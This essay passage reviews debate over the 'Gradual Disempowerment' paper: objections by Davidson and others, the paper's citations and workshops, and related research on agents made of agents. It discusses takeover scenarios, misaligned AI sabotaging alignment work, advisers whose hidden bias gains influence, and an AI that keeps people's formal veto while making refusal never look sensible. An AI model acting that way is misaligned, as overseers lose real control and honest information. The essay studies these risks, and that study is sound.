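Davidson objects to the incentive version's claim that nobody can stop the process alone and that attempts to stop it together will fail. If researchers solve alignment, leaders could ask truthful and extremely capable assistants where current policy is heading. He thinks this would make it fairly easy for them to avoid disaster. Only a few governments and companies would have to cooperate, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. In the worst case, he suggests, leaders could upload their minds or wait in a bunker while the competition ran its course, then take control of whatever their AI delegates had won.

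One of the paper's co-authors replied that there may be no obvious way to share the gains from cooperation. For example, two countries might both benefit from slowing down, but the leading country wants 60% of the benefit and the other wants half. Their advisers could prove that a deal would help both countries but not settle which deal is right. The co-author also thought some leaders would knowingly accept a bad long-term result. They might take a hundred years of wealth and power and leave what happens afterwards to their AI. Others would then have to make similar bargains to keep up.

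Another participant compared the warnings to reports on climate change. Scientists broadly agree on the consequences, yet governments still haven't coordinated well enough to deal with them. This is good evidence that accurate advice can fail, although climate policy requires agreement among far more parties than Davidson has in mind. His optimism is reasonable if a handful of actors control advanced AI, but less so if dozens do.

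Ordinary citizens would first need someone to supply their AI advisers. Kulveit expected the most capable systems to come from powerful companies and governments, whose interests would shape what the systems were aligned to. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that governments are unlikely to let citizens have AI systems capable of organising effective protests.

Advice can also transfer control to the adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal account of a system that can only talk to its user. The system gains influence as the user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. A test before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but later conversations change how much harm an answer can do. For example, a minister who rejects one recommendation in five during the first year might reject one in fifty by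 the fifth year. This growing trust is justified if the adviser is honest and competent, but if the adviser has a slight, undetected bias, that bias affects more decisions every year.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how AI use can disempower individuals, distinguishes disempowerment from deference. People can follow advice without losing anything important, while a false picture of the world can badly disempower someone who acts sincerely on their own values. The paper also expects people to lose out to teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. AI advisers could therefore speed up the disempowerment they were supposed to prevent, because people who use them will displace those who don't.

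Davidson also thought most of the work could wait, because gradual problems give people time to study them and future AI could help. Mowshowitz partly agreed. He thought it was dangerous to ask an AI to solve alignment, because that AI might not be reliably aligned itself, but much less dangerous to ask an aligned AI to prevent gradual disempowerment. However, he worried that people may first do things they can't undo, such as releasing very capable models to everyone. Kulveit worried that weaker AI systems would change the institutions that build AI before those institutions built stronger systems. These replies are reasons to work early on irreversible decisions, but not on every part of the problem.

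### Does the argument need misaligned AI after all?

Davidson thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He thinks there are coherent scenarios in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power, but guesses that they are ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. So he treats gradual disempowerment as a way of looking at those two risks rather than as an important risk of its own.

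Kulveit answered that whether the argument requires misalignment depends on what "aligned" means. He thought the argument worked without misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves of, and isn't egregiously bad at settling conflicts between the developer's wishes. If an aligned AI must instead carry out humanity's idealised wishes, he said, the argument does require misalignment, but only because that definition counts anything that goes wrong as misalignment. Davidson found the clarification useful but disagreed even under the first definition. If AI systems behaved that well, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about systems that seek power.

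Another commenter objected to that comparison because AI systems that reliably do what their developers want presumably don't seek power against them either, so both dangers should shrink. One of the paper's co-authors challenged Davidson's condition on different grounds, arguing that saying the argument relies on misalignment concedes little, because today's systems aren't aligned and competitive pressures are already at work.

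Davidson's more original objection is that AI systems might not stay misaligned in the way that makes gradual disempowerment most distinctive, which is to be somewhat misaligned but not plotting against anyone. Over the years this would take, developers would have millions of very capable systems working on alignment. If these were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help improve the next until the problem disappeared. If they were misaligned enough to sabotage the work, the danger would again be an ordinary takeover. Davidson acknowledged that systems might chase reward without helping or sabotaging anyone, but thought people would probably notice. His reasoning is plausible, though it assumes that companies would want their products to become more truthful.

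He dropped that assumption when he tried to make the best case for the paper. His scenario has about twenty leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt models for particular markets. The firms find that flattering, subtly addictive products sell well. Customers don't want to hear that humanity is losing its future, so most choose AI systems that play down the danger. They also adopt beliefs that justify their choices, such as that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects or that nobody should care what happens in twenty years. Some people who disagree use AI less and start fewer companies, while others change their minds to fit what they are doing, so dissenters hold a shrinking share of the world's resources.

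Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected. It strengthens the incentive version because it doesn't rely on the claim that institutions are agents, but it requires accepting that the AI systems are somewhat misaligned with their users.

Writers who classify AI risks have also had trouble with the category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That is close to Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms. But the example it models comes from a gradual disempowerment scenario and contains no such event. In that example, general-purpose AI displaces human labour, people lose their autonomy, and eventually they can't afford to survive. The two scenarios require different precautions, since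 a society could become very resilient to shocks and still not need most of its members.

### Would a takeover come first?

One reader of Kulveit's post stopped after the executive summary, partly because they expected AI to improve faster and power to become more concentrated than the scenario assumes. They also doubted that society would keep roughly its present structure long enough for the scenario to play out. This objection is about whether there would be time to test either version of the argument, not about the reasoning in them.

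Kulveit conceded that gradual disempowerment matters most if a rapid loss of control doesn't happen first. He added that the gradual process makes coups more likely, but a reader had to ask whether he meant coups by people, AI systems or both. Mowshowitz divides the future into two phases. In the first, people have to solve alignment and avoid catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, in the second they have to keep control of a world full of more capable systems. He considers gradual disempowerment the default result of the second phase.

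The possibility of an earlier takeover lowers the probability of gradual disempowerment less than one might think. If there is a 40% chance of a takeover and, without one, a 10% chance of gradual disempowerment, the overall chance of gradual disempowerment is 0.6 × 10%, or 6%. The objection is decisive only for someone who thinks a takeover is nearly certain.

The word "gradual" may also mislead people about the order of events. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher known as Davidad, who forecasts that economic competition or psychological manipulation could make people irrecoverably lose control within one to five years, while extinction might take ten to twenty. On that schedule, gradual disempowerment could become irreversible before many of the takeovers that people expect to come first.

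### Is a smaller share of influence a catastrophe?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted the conclusion of both versions of the argument, that humans might lose relative power, but argued that this could be good. The commenter gave the example of aristocrats, who lost influence in the Industrial Revolution, though many remained comfortable and most other people became better off. The commenter also argued that AI systems might have interests that matter morally, and that humans and AI systems could both benefit from trading with each other.

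Others asked what people could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. The commenter answered that people could own land, businesses and investments, as retired people do now. He or she added that the law would protect them, as it already protects each person from everyone else, who together could easily overpower them. A sceptic asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have used law to keep humans out of their habitats.

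The comparison with individuals has a weakness. Laws against theft protect a weak person partly because almost everyone else wants the same protection. AI systems might want to protect one another's property but not that of humans, much as slave-owning societies protected the property of citizens.

The sceptic also asked whether AI systems would earn better returns than humans and eventually own everything. Suppose humans begin with 99% of all capital and AI systems with 1%, and each side reinvests everything it earns. If humans earn 5% a year and AI systems 7%, the two will own equal amounts after about 240 years. If AI systems earn 20%, it will take about 34 years. Davidson would reply that humans need not earn less, because they can have AI systems invest for them. If so, the commenter's future is stable as long as those systems are loyal and the law remains in force.

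Davidson also questioned whether people should want to stay in charge of everything. In his view, humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern much better. He thought leaving decisions to humans in such a world would be like letting a ten-year-old make important choices, and that not handing over control could be a grave mistake.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Shareholders who leave every decision to a manager but can still dismiss her aren't disempowered in this sense. Much of the handover Davidson recommends could therefore be harmless, provided people could reverse it. By the paper's own account, someone still has to judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, so the definition won't settle the dispute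 with people who would be content to live as well-treated pets. For those who do value human control, the test should be whether people can still change course, and a falling share of income is only indirect evidence that they can't.

### Are the mechanisms clear enough to test?

Several sympathetic readers wanted more detail. One commenter on Kulveit's post liked the paper but said each of its examples illustrated one abstract point. They wanted a long, partly arbitrary story about how the pieces might fit together in practice, and had hoped for an expanded version of TASRA, Critch and Russell's classification of AI harms. Another commenter had tried to write such a story and put the probability of anything even roughly similar happening at 0.1%, because any detailed forecast is almost certain to be wrong somewhere.

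Davidson wanted to know which harmful activities would become profitable, such as releasing dangerous emissions or abandoning food production, and how strong the incentives would be. These details would be more useful than a story because a researcher could compare the profit from each activity with the cost of regulating it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about military AI alone. It calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, so that long-term studies might detect the process before it does serious damage.

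Kulveit was less sympathetic to complaints about clarity. He insisted that the introduction takes ten minutes to read and could hardly be clearer. In his post he suggested that some readers "flinch" from the argument towards more familiar risks, and that AI companies have little to gain from engaging with it. A commenter replied that people reject most unfamiliar theories after a short summary, so their rejection of this one needs no special explanation. Kulveit may be right about these readers and companies, but that doesn't address objections from people who have read the paper and found a gap in it.

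"Gradual Disempowerment" says that the economy, the state and culture influence one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others. Davidson asked why, if they start out serving people fairly well, they wouldn't help to keep one another that way.

A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence. Every point they lose in the economy costs them j points of political influence, and every point they lose in politics costs them k more points in the economy. Their total economic loss is

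10 × (1 + jk + (jk)² + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − jk), if jk is between −1 and 1.

If j and k are both 0.5, the loss grows from 10 points to about 13 and stops. If jk is 1 or more, it keeps growing until people have no influence left. But j could be negative, if people who lose economic influence respond by organising and so gain political influence. With j at −0.5 and k still at 0.5, they use that gain to win back part of what they lost, and the loss shrinks to 8 points. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could change as AI improves. The paper gives reasons to expect high values, such as corporate lobbying, but the calculation shows that mutual influence alone isn't enough to make the loss keep growing.

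In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes the sociological case for a negative j. He argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* considers only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as passive onlookers. Disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance, from the English weavers who smashed power looms in 1811–12 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, and he thinks they may be better placed to organise. His criticism applies mainly to the incentive version of the argument, which holds only if coordinated resistance fails.

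The paper replies that AI-assisted security forces could keep a revolution from succeeding, and that strikes would no longer be effective. The Luddites had little lasting success even when employers still needed workers. But Jedlička's point is also about timing, because people can resist while they still have leverage. The fear of losing it may mobilise them, and the paper doesn't show that they would wait too long.

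Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union has stronger traditions of labour rights and social security than the United States, and China's government controls companies much more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that competition would eventually force them all in the same direction. Until then, researchers could use these differences to check whether citizens keep more influence in countries that rely on their work for longer.

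## Did the paper's success spread hierarchical-agency thinking?

*Gradual Disempowerment* made its conclusion much better known than the research behind it. Later writers mostly cite it for the claim that people could lose influence without a takeover, and they attribute the loss to competition and cost. Some researchers study how agents combine into larger agents, but most of their links with Kulveit predate the paper or are independent of it.

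### What would count as influence?

A paper can become popular without changing what researchers work on, so it helps to decide first what evidence would count. The paper would have spread hierarchical agency if it led later researchers or funders to do any of these things:

- explain a loss of human influence by the goals of a superagent, such as a company that no longer needs its staff
- cite the 2022 ACS announcement or Kulveit's 2024 dialogue
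- develop the formal theory that Kulveit said was missing
- pay people to develop it

A work that cites the paper only for its warning shows that the conclusion spread, but not that hierarchical-agency thinking did. A new theory of group agents isn't enough evidence by itself either, because philosophers were writing about group agents long before 2025. The theory would have to be influenced by Kulveit or his co-authors, and that influence would have to come from the paper rather than from an earlier acquaintance.

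### How much attention did the paper get?

In April 2026, the Longterm Wiki, a secondary reference site, listed 49 citations of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), two of which it labelled influential. The total averages between three and four a month since publication, though other services may count differently.

The paper has also become a standard example of a gradual scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* describes a new class of "gradual scenarios" that includes work by Krook, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, and by Kasirzadeh. It criticizes two of these accounts in detail, Kasirzadeh's and the one by Kulveit and colleagues.

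LessWrong readers vote on posts, which gives each post a score called karma. On Kulveit's profile page, which runs to May 2026, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* had 261 points and his essay on successionism had 240. *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores*, whose title is the closest on the page to the agent version of the argument, had 67. That post is also much shorter, and karma depends on timing and on who is reading, so the comparison only hints at what readers wanted from him.

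### How do later works explain the danger?

Six works from July 2025 to September 2026 give a better idea of which version spread. Each discusses gradual disempowerment and indicates how people would lose influence. Together they cover law, governance, philosophy and the everyday use of chatbots. They aren't a random sample of the works that cite the paper, so the exact proportions mean little.

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) summarises a project that Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit mentored for MATS, a research training programme. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) applies the idea to legal systems, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) compares it with a different route to the same outcome.

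| Work | How people lose influence | Closest version |
|---|---|---|
| GideonF | Competition, and influence-seeking within social, political and cultural systems | Incentive version, with room for the agent version |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Teams of people and AI outcompete people who work alone | Incentive version |
| *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* | Institutions remove human judgement because it is slow and expensive | Incentive version |
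| *Superintelligence and Law* | Law and AI agents gradually reshape each other | Neither |
| *Why do we need social singularity?* | AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power | Neither |
| *The Veto Variable* | Competition selects among many systems, and no agent has to intend the result | Incentive version |

None of these explanations depends on a superagent. If one of the works cites Kulveit's earlier posts elsewhere, its authors knew the idea but may not have needed it.

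*Superintelligence and Law* comes fairly close to hierarchical-agency thinking without adopting it. The paper discusses "legal alignment", which means designing AI agents to follow legal rules. The agents could also change the law, which would then change later agents, although people usually imagine only the law constraining the agents. For example, AI agents might argue most commercial cases, and courts might adapt their procedures to arguments that no human lawyer could prepare in time. After enough such changes, the law might work well for AI agents and be nearly useless to people, a result the paper calls legal disempowerment. This two-way influence resembles the relation between a superagent and its subagents, but the argument doesn't require the law to have goals.

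*The Veto Variable* provides more direct evidence. It treats people's power to overrule an AI system as a hindrance to the system, whatever its goal. It argues that even for a single system with a correctly specified concern for human welfare and no competitors, it could be rational to leave people with formal authority but no real power. For example, a system that runs a city's hospitals might learn to present budgets so that refusing one never looks sensible. The patients would do well and the mayor would still sign every budget, but an objective that measures the patients' welfare would barely reflect the mayor's loss of power.

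The authors contrast this with the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, which they read as relying on competition among many systems. But in May 2024 Kulveit had argued that a single powerful agent could lose its reasons to accommodate people. His argument differs from theirs because his agent was a company or a state, and he didn't assume that it cared about human welfare. Still, someone who knew Kulveit's earlier argument would probably have mentioned it in that comparison.

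### The authors' attempts to pass it on

By May 2025, Douglas had noticed that some readers took the paper to be mainly about competition. In his list of research projects, he pointed out that societies already contain patterns that seek influence, though nobody designed them, and that these patterns can grow without competitive pressure. Technology can also strengthen some of a person's drives at the expense of others, as certain drugs do, even if nobody gains an advantage from it.

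This affects which remedies would work. If competition were the whole problem, a world government that could regulate it might be a complete solution. Douglas wanted somebody to work out which problems would remain under such a government. Its officials could still build factions, buy votes and flatter their superiors.

Readers' narrower interpretation is understandable, since nearly all of the published argument works without superagents. Douglas's list is a clearer attempt to interest people in the older research. In a section headed "Civilisational Alignment / Hierarchical Agency", Douglas summarises the danger as a civilisation that becomes much more powerful and then "ceases to need us".

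Douglas describes two ways to misunderstand this. One is to look only at the whole, which may lead people to conclude that they can't lose control of civilisation because they are the civilisation. The other is to look only at how the parts influence the whole, which may lead people to want to give individuals more power, for instance by strengthening democracy. But institutions also shape what individuals want and vote for. Healthy democracies have constitutions and courts, and citizens who want to keep them.

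He therefore hoped for a new subfield that would extend game theory to agents at every scale. As a test case, he suggested formally explaining why the US Constitution doesn't lead to centralisation of power. He expected the full problem to be extremely hard, and his best guess was that people would have to wait for early, aligned AGI systems to solve it. That could have given students a reason to choose a different project from the list.

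Douglas promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent to him, and later noted that seven had arrived. He didn't say what the plans were about. Commenters on his post mainly discussed whether AI could complement human workers and how agency works in language models. One said they couldn't form a coherent picture of gradual disempowerment that matched the paper's claims.

The authors also organised workshops. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, named Duvenaud, Ammann, Douglas and Kulveit as the organisers of the first, on 14 July 2025. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, listed hierarchical agency among six fields the workshop would build on, alongside political theory, cooperative AI, economics, mechanism design and history. Its questions included whether agency would come to operate at ever-larger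 scales.

*Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes at least two talks close to Kulveit's interests. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher with his own theory of composite agents, argued that future beings will differ greatly in power and intelligence, so people should aim for healthy relations between unequals, as between parent and child. This is nearly the same problem as Kulveit's question of how a superagent could be kind to its subagents. Kirthana Singh Khurana, a legal scholar, argued that society faces similar problems in aligning corporations and AI systems with the public good.

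Other speakers worked within the incentive version. Morgan MacInnes and Liam Patell both made arguments about competition between states that don't require a theory of what a state is. Patell answered MacInnes with a game-theoretic argument that if there are only two states, they can reach an equilibrium that preserves welfare.

The later announcements don't mention hierarchical agency. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) invited people to a workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025 to consider what comes next, assuming that AI would be transformative and that people could control or align it. The workshop's three themes matched the paper's three systems, with governance in place of the state. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* (2026) announced the third workshop, held in Berkeley on 23 and 24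 May 2026. Its themes were political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change, and its speakers included Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch and Krueger.

After July 2025 the organisers stopped naming hierarchical agency among the fields they wanted to draw on, but kept the paper's questions about economics, politics and culture. Participants may still have discussed superagents. Anders Sandberg's talk at the second workshop, for example, had "Cyborg Leviathans" in its title.

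### What happened to the research at ACS?

The research was already isolated before the paper appeared. In the introduction to his 2024 dialogue, Kulveit worried that the work at ACS had become too distant from ordinary discussions of AI safety. He had repeatedly tried to write a good introduction to hierarchical agency and never finished one, so he explained it to Claude instead. In a footnote, he mentioned the practical problems, including difficulty coordinating with others and "incomprehensibility to funders".

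The paper's early success didn't solve this. When ACS was new, its funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But by June 2025, four months after the paper came out, a lack of money had nearly ended its experiments on bargaining between AI systems. Kulveit thought anyone who hoped AI representatives would protect people should want the results of such experiments.

ACS Research has offered to pay for related work. Its undated hiring post lists three positions in Prague, London or the San Francisco Bay Area, with contracts of one to two years paying $80,000 to $300,000. One is for a "Gradual Disempowerment Research Fellow", who could do economic modelling, historical analysis or theoretical work on multi-agent dynamics. The fellow could work on hierarchical agency but wouldn't have to. The other two positions focus on the psychology and social behaviour of AI systems, including how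 ideologies spread among them. The post is indirect evidence, but the best there is, that anyone has paid for research on hierarchical agency since the paper.

Kulveit's publications moved in the same direction. His profile page lists nineteen posts from June 2025 to May 2026. Six are announcements, summaries or talks connected with the workshops, and five are about roles, personas, introspection and identity in AI systems. None has hierarchical agency in its title. The posts on AI identity may eventually help explain what makes something a single agent, since a model that runs in thousands of conversations at once is an unusually hard case.

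Kulveit hasn't given up on the theory, however. His MATS mentor profile, *Jan Kulveit*, lists his current research as human-AI systems and "mathematical theories of cooperation and kindness across scales". The ACS entry at Charles University's *Natural and artificial intelligence* names six contributors, including Kulveit and Ammann, and still lists active inference among the group's methods. Douglas, who gave a different affiliation on the paper, now describes himself as an ACS researcher working on agency and optimisation. The group therefore kept or gained people who could continue the work.

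Kulveit's page lists the paper and the theory under separate headings. He recommends *Gradual Disempowerment* to people interested in messy systems of humans and AI. For "actually good mathematized theories of cooperation and coordination", he recommends the 2024 dialogue, the essay on self-unalignment and a post by Ngo. Two of the three predate the paper and none contains a finished theory, so he probably had no newer statement of his own to recommend.

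### Who else studies agents made of agents?

Shallow Review puts this work in its "Aligning what?" category, which covers attempts to align things larger or smaller than a single AI system, such as markets, institutions and the drives within one model. It estimates five to ten full-time staff for the whole category, which includes Ngo, Emmett Shear and his company Softmax, Full-Stack Alignment, the AI Objectives Institute and Kulveit. *Gradual Disempowerment* is not among the seven outputs listed for the category.

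Ngo's theory is the closest to hierarchical agency. He calls it coalitional or "scale-free", meaning that the same description should apply at every level. In a comment on the dialogue, he objected to Kulveit's word "hierarchical" because a theory can have levels without being scale-free, for instance if it describes three layers that do entirely different things. He thought "coalitional" captured the idea better because coalitions divide into smaller coalitions, as Western civilisation divides into countries and countries into provinces. Kulveit had also asked for the same type of object at every level, so they disagree mainly about the name.

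Kulveit and Ngo clearly influenced each other independently of the paper. Kulveit's dialogue from November 2024 already refers to Ngo's work on how minds make their values more systematic. Ngo wrote that, for his own post, he had drafted a note on their disagreement about terms, and Kulveit now recommends that post.

Ngo also co-wrote *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), which contains some of the mathematics Kulveit hoped for. It models subagents, and the agent they form together, as probability distributions over outcomes. Ngo and his co-authors prove that combining can't make every subagent strictly better off if there are only two possible outcomes, or if the combined agent takes a weighted average of the subagents' probabilities. Every subagent can be strictly better off with three or more outcomes under logarithmic pooling, which multiplies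 the subagents' probabilities, each raised to the power of that subagent's weight, and rescales the results to add up to one.

A small example shows how everyone can gain. Suppose a chatbot has two parts, each with a target of 98% plain answers. The first part's other targets are 1.5% refusals and 0.5% jokes, and the second part's are 0.5% refusals and 1.5% jokes. With equal weights, the pooled probability of each response is proportional to the square root of the product of the two parts' target probabilities. Plain answers rise to about 98.26%, and refusals and jokes each get about 0.87%.

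One way to measure a part's welfare is to take the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the responses the whole produces:

Wᵢ(Q) = Σ Q(o) ln Pᵢ(o),

where Pᵢ is the part's distribution, Q is the distribution that actually determines the response, and the sum runs over the possible responses o. Each part scores about −0.109 when its own distribution determines the response and −0.102 under the pooled one, so both gain. They gain because refusals and jokes together fall from 2% to about 1.7%, and each part likes plain answers far more than either.

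If plain answers and refusals were the only options, the whole would give plain answers at a rate between those of its two parts. It could never favour a response more strongly than both parts did when they favoured the same one, and if they favoured different responses, it couldn't move towards both.

In the dialogue, Kulveit said he wanted a "win-win" relationship among his own desires, in which they "trust the whole". A combination that benefits every part is one way to make this precise. But the authors apply the result to personas in language models. They find that bringing out a harmful persona and then suppressing it improves alignment more than reinforcing a good persona alone. Nobody could yet use the result to work out how an automated company would treat its former staff.

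The other programmes have weaker links to Kulveit. Ryan Lowe presented Full-Stack Alignment at the first workshop, arguing that researchers should align AI together with the institutions that develop and deploy it, and that written instructions and preference rankings are poor ways to specify values. The organisers also announced Shear as a speaker, but their later summary doesn't include a talk by him. These invitations show that the authors knew of both programmes, but not that either grew out of the paper.

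*A Phylogeny of Agents*, by the research group Equilibria, proposes to trace how different fields developed their own ideas of an agent. An economist may see an ant colony as a market, while a biologist sees it as a single organism. Similarly, an automated firm could look well aligned to an economist who checks its profits and badly aligned to someone studying how firms affect one another. *A Phylogeny of Agents* starts from Dennett's intentional stance, as Kulveit did, and this shared source explains much of its resemblance to his work.

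Some newer work on group agents follows other traditions. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) warns that AGI might emerge as a "patchwork" of less capable systems with complementary skills. The paper takes the idea of a group agent from List and Pettit and the picture of many cooperating services from Drexler.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) addresses almost exactly Kulveit's question, which is when it makes sense to treat a group of agents as one agent. The authors worry that simple AI systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has individually. They credit this concern to Drexler and a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and many others. Kulveit was one of the report's dozens of authors, so he may have helped spread the idea through that report rather than through the gradual disempowerment paper. But being one of so many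 authors is weak evidence that he did.

### Why did the conclusion spread further than the theory?

The authors' standing helped the paper. Duvenaud was a professor who had worked at Anthropic, and the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* also identifies him as a chair holder at the institute, which supported the first workshop. An academic with these connections can bring economists and political scientists together more easily than a small group in Prague can.

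Rapid progress in AI probably helped as well. In January 2025 a reader could still treat an economy without human workers as a distant possibility, but that became harder over the following months. If progress drove the interest, other accounts of a slow loss of control should also have become more popular. The "new class" of gradual scenarios fits this, though the paper may have drawn readers to some of those works.

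But neither explanation accounts for why the conclusion spread more than the theory, since Kulveit and Douglas promoted both to much the same readers during the same period of rapid progress. The main reason is that people could use the paper's argument immediately. An economist can model what happens when wages fall, and a lawyer can ask what happens when AI agents help to write the law. People who want to extend hierarchical agency first have to help work out the basic theory.

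Mowshowitz's reaction also suggests that the presentation mattered. He headed one section of his essay "We Finally Have a Good Paper" and wrote that he had been trying to say a version of the same thing for some time, with little success. He already believed the conclusion and didn't need a theory of superagents to recognise it, but he had lacked a careful statement of the argument to give to other people.
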